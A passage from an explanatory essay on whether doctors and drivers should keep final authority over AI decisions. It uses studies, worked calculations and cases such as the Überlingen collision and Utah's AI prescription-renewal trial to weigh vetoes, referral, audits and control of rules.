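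Deciding before seeing the AI's result may protect a doctor in court, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether this also applies when the AI misses the abnormality.

### Asking for a reason

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists asking people why they accepted or rejected advice as a cognitive forcing method. It also warns that interrupting people too much can increase mental effort and worsen performance.

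If a hospital requires a reason only for an override, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, which could encourage overreliance. Requiring a reason only for acceptance would have the opposite effect. Requiring a reason for both is fairer but takes longer, and people may stop giving honest answers. Prescribers in Alabama picked meaningless reasons from a list to get past allergy alerts. A question that asks the doctor to name a finding that supports or contradicts the advice would be harder to answer automatically, but neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Everett and colleagues tested this, so its benefit for professionals is unproven.

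### When explanations help

An explanation helps people detect an error if checking it is easier than solving the problem themselves. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only under this condition. For example, an AI that diagnoses kidney failure could point to the blood test it used. A doctor can then check within seconds whether the result is recent and belongs to the right patient. A paragraph arguing that the patient's symptoms fit a rare disease is much harder to check, because the doctor also needs to know which other diseases fit and what the paragraph leaves out.

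Explanations can also encourage people to search for evidence that agrees with the AI, according to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions. They recommend explanations that prompt people to check the advice themselves.

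Pesapane's mammography experiment had a more positive result. When a heat map showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI, radiologists followed its wrong grades about half as often, in 17.8% of cases when they saw the AI's grade first and 17.2% when they decided first. But the radiologists always used the heat maps in the last of three rounds, after seeing the same mammograms twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Also, if the researchers altered the grades but not the heat maps, a mismatch between the two may have revealed the errors, whereas a real mistake might come with a heat map that supports it.

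An earlier chest X-ray study, covered in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023), found that drawing a box around the suspicious area reduced the harm from wrong AI results. Radiologists in that study also used the box in the last round. Both results fit the idea that people benefit from explanations they can check quickly, but a trial that randomised the order of the rounds would be more convincing.

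### Confidence scores

A confidence score is well calibrated if the AI is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A doctor can then compare the score with their own chance of being right. But the score doesn't show which recommendations are wrong. Among 1,000 recommendations with 90% confidence, about 100 will be wrong, and they will have the same score as the right ones.

Buçinca and colleagues found that showing participants how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone. The simulated AI erred by failing to recognise an ingredient that participants could see in the picture, but a confidence score does not indicate where to look.

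The traffic light in the ChatGPT trial was also a confidence display, but it combined ratings from several models and used colour to show physicians when to be careful. These differences may explain its better result, although the physicians were also trained and did a very different task.

### Referring uncertain cases

An AI can use its confidence to decide which cases a person should handle, instead of displaying it, an approach called selective referral. This may suit tasks where people are bad at combining their own evidence with the AI's, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues were.

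The threshold for referral should depend on how reliable the person is and how much their time costs. If the AI has a probability c of being right, the person would be wrong with probability h, an error does harm L and a human decision costs k, the system should refer a case when

(1 − c) × L > h × L + k

which is the same as c < 1 − h − k/L. Suppose the person is wrong in 5% of cases and a decision costs 1% as much as an error. The system should then refer any case in which its confidence is below 94%.

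Suppose the system processes 10,000 scans. It decides 9,000 itself and gets 1% of them, or 90, wrong. It refers the other 1,000 to a radiologist, who gets 50 wrong, where the system would have got 200 wrong. Referral therefore cuts total errors from 290 to 140. But the radiologist never sees the 90 scans on which the system was confident and wrong, so final authority over the referred scans can't help those patients.

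Raising the threshold would catch some of these errors but give the radiologist more work. It would still miss errors that the AI makes with near-total confidence. For example, the image classifier that detected snow instead of wolves could label a husky in snow as a wolf with very high confidence.

Running a model several times and discarding the recommendations it seldom repeats removes many erratic mistakes, but it has the same weakness, because a mistake the model makes every time will pass. Lopez and colleagues gave language models a clinician's reasoning that included harmful next steps, and ran each case 20 times. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the repetition of potentially fatal recommendations from 32.1% to 5.3%, and of moderately harmful ones from 54.6% to 23.0%.

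Radiologists could look for confident errors by reviewing a random sample of the scans that the AI decided alone. A 2% sample of the 9,000 scans would contain only about two of the 90 errors, so this review would not protect every patient. Radiologists could use it to estimate how often the system fails, but a good estimate would take many samples.

### Monitoring the driver

Car manufacturers have to infer from a driver's behaviour whether they are paying attention. A sensor can measure force or touch on the steering wheel, and a camera can estimate where the driver is looking and whether their eyes are closing. Wheel sensors are a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. A camera can detect that the driver is looking away from the road, but not whether a driver who is facing the road has noticed a cyclist.

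A camera system also needs a limit on how long a driver may look away. If the limit is five seconds, a driver at 110 km/h who repeatedly looks away for four seconds will travel 122 metres each time without seeing the road or triggering a warning. A shorter limit would catch this, but might also penalise a driver for checking a mirror or looking carefully into another lane.

Escalating alerts become louder or more frequent if the driver doesn't respond, and the car may eventually stop. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study of new Tesla drivers, the alerts changed what drivers did with their hands, but drivers who responded quickly did not necessarily stay attentive.

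Every driver in that study received the warnings, so it can't show how distracted people would have been without them. A better experiment would randomly assign drivers to different alerts and measure how soon they noticed a hazard the car missed. An automatic stop doesn't depend on the driver's attention and may be the most reliable part of an escalating system, but it can be dangerous in a motorway lane. It also doesn't help when a driver responds to every warning and then looks away again.

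### Practice and planted errors

Even an attentive person needs enough skill to do better than the machine. Bainbridge suggested that operators run an automated process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if manual operation is impractical. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of.

A hospital could follow the first suggestion by switching off a colonoscopy AI for a random tenth of examinations. If the AI raises detection by 9 percentage points, this would lower average detection by 0.9 points. To make up for that, practising without the AI would have to raise detection in the other nine-tenths by at least 1 point, unless the hospital also valued being prepared for a system failure. There is no good trial evidence yet on how much unaided practice doctors need, or whether it prevents the loss of skill that the Polish colonoscopy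 study may have found.

Medical schools are beginning to teach students to work with AI before they depend on it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot. Such a pilot can show that a course is practical, but not that its students will catch more errors years later.

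Planted errors can test whether people are still checking the AI's advice. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If a hospital planted 100 wrong AI suggestions and its doctors caught 80, it could estimate their detection rate to within about 8 percentage points. Waiting for natural errors would take much longer if the AI was usually right. The hospital would need to reveal each test before it affected a patient, and natural errors might be harder to notice than planted ones.

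Experiments show that planted errors work as a measurement, but they may not make people more careful. The nurses and physicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the wrong recommendations despite receiving immediate feedback. Frequent tests could also make people so suspicious that they reject good advice.

### Adding a second person

A second person can catch what the first misses, but is less useful if the same AI has misled them both. In the British study reported by AuntMinnie, readers who used the AI missed 61% of the cancers it had missed, compared with 29% when they worked without it. If two readers' mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 37% of these cancers when both used the AI (0.61 × 0.61) and about 18% when only one did (0.61 × 0.29).

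Both figures are probably too low, because real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers. The calculation also covers only cases that the AI got wrong. On other cases, the reader without AI would lose the benefit of its correct prompts. Still, the calculation suggests that a hospital with two readers should consider keeping one of them independent of the AI. A second person costs money, which was presumably one reason Uber reduced its test crews to a single driver before the Tempe crash. None of the studies above randomly varied the number of supervisors while keeping the AI the same.

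### Auditing acceptance as well as overrides

Hospitals often record overrides because they are easy to count. The compliance guide *The EU AI Act* recommends structured override protocols and named staff with the authority and technical means to switch the system off. The advice is sensible, but the guide does not test whether it improves decisions.

An audit that examines only overrides will miss most overreliance. If a doctor accepts every recommendation, there will be no overrides to examine. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations and 500 are wrong. Doctors override 200 of the wrong ones and 190 of the right ones. Reviewers who examine all 390 overrides will find that about half were justified, but will see none of the 300 wrong recommendations that doctors accepted. A random sample of 390 accepted recommendations would contain about 12 of the 300 wrong ones.

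Comparing decisions made with and without AI can also mislead if staff choose when to use it. In a German breast-screening programme, radiologists could see whether the AI had tagged a mammogram as normal before choosing which software to read it with. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that some radiologists read the "normal" cases in the AI software and the rest in other software. The group read with AI therefore contained more apparently normal mammograms, and the researchers had to change their analysis.

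A hospital can avoid this by choosing cases for review at random, including cases the AI decided without a person. It should also keep the original advice and any first opinion the doctor recorded. The reviewers should judge each case before they see the AI's advice, which may otherwise anchor their judgment.

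## Should a human always have the final say?

A hospital can warn its doctors about AI errors, train them and audit their decisions, and still get worse results than if it had let the AI decide alone. In other cases, removing the doctor would be a serious mistake. Whether the doctor should have the final say depends partly on accuracy, but also on the harm each kind of error does and the need for someone to answer for the outcome.

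### Are people and AI better together?

Augmentation means a person with AI does better than a person alone. Synergy is harder to achieve, because the pair must do better than either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, pairs did worse than the better of the human and the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

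Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If doctors' test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 is a gain of about 5 points and a g of −0.35 is a loss of 3.5 points.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a similar pattern in studies from 2020 to 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. The g was 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. The confidence intervals for the two synergy results overlap, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that people have become worse at working with AI.

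In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. These pairs did better than either the human or the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns, using an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They classified 55% of hotel reviews correctly as real or fake alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

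These averages are a weak guide to any particular safety-critical job. The 2026 analysis combines measures as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality, and its results vary greatly between experiments. The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out eight outliers reduces the loss to −0.20. The comparison is also based on the better performer as identified after each experiment, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers. A model from another company rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors, but Vaccaro and colleagues say the process needs larger independent audits.

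Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments must have used models weaker than today's. If the 2024 pattern still holds, giving a human the final say will reduce accuracy more as AI improves relative to people.

### When overrides help

The effect of overrides on a yes-or-no decision is simple to calculate. Let a be the AI's accuracy, o the share of its answers that a person overrides, and q the share of those overrides that are right. Each right override corrects a mistake, and each wrong one turns a correct answer into a mistake, so

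accuracy of the pair = a + oq − o(1 − q) = a + o(2q − 1)

Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Suppose the AI is right 92% of the time and a doctor overrides 10% of its answers. If 40% of the overrides are right, overall accuracy falls to 90%, but if 70% are right, it rises to 96%.

In 1,000 cases, this AI makes 80 mistakes. The doctor whose overrides are right 40% of the time corrects 40 of them but reverses 60 of the 920 correct answers, which lowers accuracy from 92% to 90%. To reach 96% accuracy with the same 100 overrides, the doctor would have to correct 70 mistakes and reverse 30 correct answers.

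A more accurate AI makes it harder for a doctor to improve on its advice. If the AI's accuracy rose to 99%, and the doctor still caught half of its mistakes and reversed the same proportion of its correct answers as before, only 7% of the overrides would be right and the pair's accuracy would be 93%. A rational doctor would override the better system less often, and so have less causal responsibility, but Douer and Meyer's students did not reduce their overrides nearly enough.

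Accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight, but mistakes in medicine are rarely equally harmful. Suppose that missing a brain bleed does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Overriding an AI's "all clear" then prevents 20 units of harm if the doctor is right and causes one unit if the doctor is wrong. If q is the probability that the doctor is right, overriding is worthwhile when 20q > 1 − q, so q must exceed 1 in 21, or about 5%. Dismissing an AI's warning reverses these harms, so it is worthwhile only if the doctor is right more than 20 times in 21.

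If a doctor overrides 100 "all clear" results and is right about ten, mistakes rise by 80. But the overrides prevent 200 units of harm and cause 90. A study that measured only accuracy would count this doctor as a failure. Hospitals could account for the difference in harm by, for example, letting any clinician order a scan that the AI rates as unnecessary but requiring two to agree before they dismiss a warning.

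### The arguments for human authority

Doctors often know things that the software doesn't, for instance that a patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest. This is the best reason to expect a person's overrides to be right. The advantage may shrink as AI systems gain access to more notes and images and talk to patients directly. Having information is a reason to consult someone, as Waymo does with its remote agents, but not necessarily to give them the final say. However, doctors may not realise that a fact matters until they see what the AI proposes, so showing them the decision before it takes effect has some value.

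Another argument is that somebody must answer for the outcome. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard made this case in an *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary, which UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases, but think doctors should keep "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". They argue that a doctor who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

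But accountability does not require a doctor to approve each decision. A medical director who understands a system and answers for its use could meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. Under the UK's law on automated vehicles, a company answers for how the car drives. Having something to lose can also distort a doctor's judgement, as when fear of a lawsuit leads to unnecessary scans. Parsons and Rodman add that a doctor truly owns a decision only if the doctor "still reasons about" it. A doctor who signs 50 AI recommendations in a row without reading them does not own those decisions in this sense, though a court might still hold the doctor responsible.

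Parsons and Rodman also argue that treatment decisions depend on what the patient wants. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose differently between a longer life and fewer side effects, and neither choice is a mistake that a more accurate system would correct. Clinical trials may not help much, because real patients often have other illnesses or goals that the trials did not consider. This is a convincing reason not to let an AI choose a treatment by itself. But the values that matter are the patient's, and a doctor can misjudge them too. The argument is also weaker for factual questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Somebody still has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but people can do so in advance for all patients.

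Finally, a flaw in a widely used system can harm more patients than one doctor's bad habit because it is repeated in many hospitals. But a human check on each case may not reveal the flaw. Suppose a system makes the same mistake in one patient out of 1,000, and 2,000 doctors each use it for 500 patients. The mistake will affect about 1,000 people, but most doctors will see it once or not at all, so they will have little reason to suspect a pattern. Somebody who collected all the doctors' overrides could find the pattern, and the manufacturer could then correct the flaw everywhere. The risk of repeated errors is therefore a better argument for giving someone the power to monitor and stop the whole system than for requiring a human veto on every case.

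Many patients want a doctor to have that veto. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a November 2026 Gallup poll in which more than half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, reported in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), only 30% were comfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment in their own care, and 60% were uncomfortable. The Gallup question included an override, which may explain part of the difference.

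The answers also depended on the task. In the Pew survey, 26% of respondents would let AI translate for a patient without any human review, but only 5% would let it decide insurance claims without review. Hospitals have good reason to respect these preferences, since patients who distrust their care may avoid it. But the surveys measure support for a doctor's right to override AI, and patients can't easily tell how well doctors use that right.

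### When the machine comes first

Automatic emergency braking acts without the driver's approval. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it at 8 metres per second squared. If the system brakes after 0.3 seconds, the car stops in about 16 metres. A driver who takes 1.2 seconds to brake will hit the pedestrian at about 43 km/h. The driver can usually cancel the automatic braking once it starts, for instance by pressing hard on the accelerator.

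Emergency braking can also be wrong, and braking hard for no reason may cause a crash from behind. But in the IIHS study of Nissan Rogues, cars with collision warnings and emergency braking hit the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without them. For such a narrow task, it makes sense to let the machine act and to judge it by its overall record.

Aviation goes further and expects pilots to follow a machine's instruction over a person's. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that coordinate with each other, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late that a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide, and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian jet's collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, while the cargo plane's system instructed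 its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended. They collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller did not know what instructions the collision-avoidance systems had given, and the guidance pilots had at the time was inconsistent about whether to follow the system or the controller. International rules now tell pilots to follow the system even if a controller disagrees, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot still flies the plane and remains the final authority under aviation law. But the systems' instructions protect people only if both crews follow them, so a crew that uses its own judgement can cause a collision even if its decision seems reasonable from the cockpit.

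Emergency braking and collision avoidance are narrow tasks that leave a person too little time to check the machine's answer. A mistaken climb or sudden stop usually does much less harm than a collision. Few medical decisions have all these features. A doctor choosing chemotherapy has days to think, and the wrong drug or dose can be fatal.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Prescription renewals are seldom very urgent, so the argument for automating them is mainly about cost and access to care. In January 2026, Utah began a trial with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready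 to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes how patients renew prescriptions through an AI. They confirm that they are in Utah and send a selfie and photo ID. A chatbot then asks about their symptoms, their other drugs and any changes in their medical history. If the AI finds a prescription ineligible for renewal, the patient can have a free video appointment with a doctor. The AI cannot issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

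The plan is to reduce human review in phases. In the first, a doctor must authorise every renewal. In the second, the company will check 10% of cases, and in the third it will check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the trial was still in its first phase after seven months, so doctors still had a veto on every case.

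At the launch, Doctronic's data showed that its AI agreed with doctors more than 99% of the time. In the first five months of the trial, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, they asked for more information, which a second physician reviewed. At least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases. But the second physician reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so this step could only raise the approval rate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and seeing the AI's recommendation may have influenced them. The state has started an independent review.

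These figures imply that, for every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither physician approved. It declined the other 280, and physicians considered about 87 of those refusals too cautious. This balance seems reasonable, because a patient whose request the AI declines can still see a doctor, while an unsafe renewal might go unnoticed. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. That would reduce unnecessary appointments but probably increase unsafe renewals.

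After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the trial, but it is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be on its own, because doctors were authorising every renewal. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The trial is supposed to help people who struggle to see or afford a doctor, but they may be less willing than others to use it. In the Pew survey, 59% of lower-income adults were open to the use of AI for prescription refills, compared with 86% of upper-income adults.

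In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the trial's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the partnership only after the system was in use. In response, the state formed a joint working group with the board. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state's experiment with AI in medicine was growing. It included pilots by three other companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

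### Three ways to divide authority

Utah's plan moves from a human veto on every case towards having people set the rules and check a sample. A third option is to divide the work by type of case.

| Arrangement | What people decide | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto on every case | Each outcome | Sepsis recommendations, Utah's first phase | Approval can become a habit |
| Control of rules and limits | What the system may do, and when to stop it | Emergency braking, force limits on robots | Nobody may notice an unusual case in time |
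| Split by type of case | The cases that the rules reserve for them | Selective referral | People never see some of the errors |

Dividing the final say between people and an AI can be more accurate than always giving it to one of them, if people's overrides are much better in some cases than in others. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 yes-or-no cases and is right in 92% of them.

| Type of case | Number | AI's accuracy | Overrides | Overrides that are right | Change in correct answers |
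|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 98% | 400 | 20% | −240 |
| Difficult | 2,000 | 68% | 600 | 80% | +360 |

The AI alone gets 9,200 cases right. A human veto on every case raises the total to 9,320, because overriding the AI helps in difficult cases more than it hurts in routine ones. Letting people override the AI only in difficult cases raises the total to 9,560. The 2026 meta-analysis similarly found that pairs did better when humans and AI divided the work, but that comparison was exploratory and does not show that the division caused the improvement.

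But the most accurate arrangement may not be the safest. In the routine cases, people correct 80 of the AI's mistakes and reverse 320 of its correct answers. If the 80 mistakes were missed brain bleeds, the 320 reversals became false alarms, and a miss is still 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the overrides would prevent 1,600 units of harm and cause 320. A hospital should then keep a person involved in routine scans, even though that lowers accuracy. If people instead dismissed the AI's warnings, their overrides would do far more harm than good.

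A split also depends on sorting the cases correctly. If the AI does the sorting, as in the MASAI breast-screening trial, a case it scores wrongly may not get the second human reader who might have caught the mistake. Rules that do not depend on the AI's judgement, such as Utah's exclusion of controlled drugs, avoid this problem but are cruder. A rule based on a drug's name cannot identify every patient for whom that drug has become dangerous.

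A human veto on every case is therefore hard to defend as a universal rule. It makes most sense when people have time to think and relevant information that the system lacks, or when the choice depends on the patient's values. It can also be worth keeping when an override has little downside and a missed problem would be disastrous. People still need control over the rules, because someone has to decide how the system should weigh different harms and when it has become too unreliable to use. Before doctors stop checking every prescription renewal, for example, someone should decide how many unsafe renewals in a sample would require doctors to resume checking them all.
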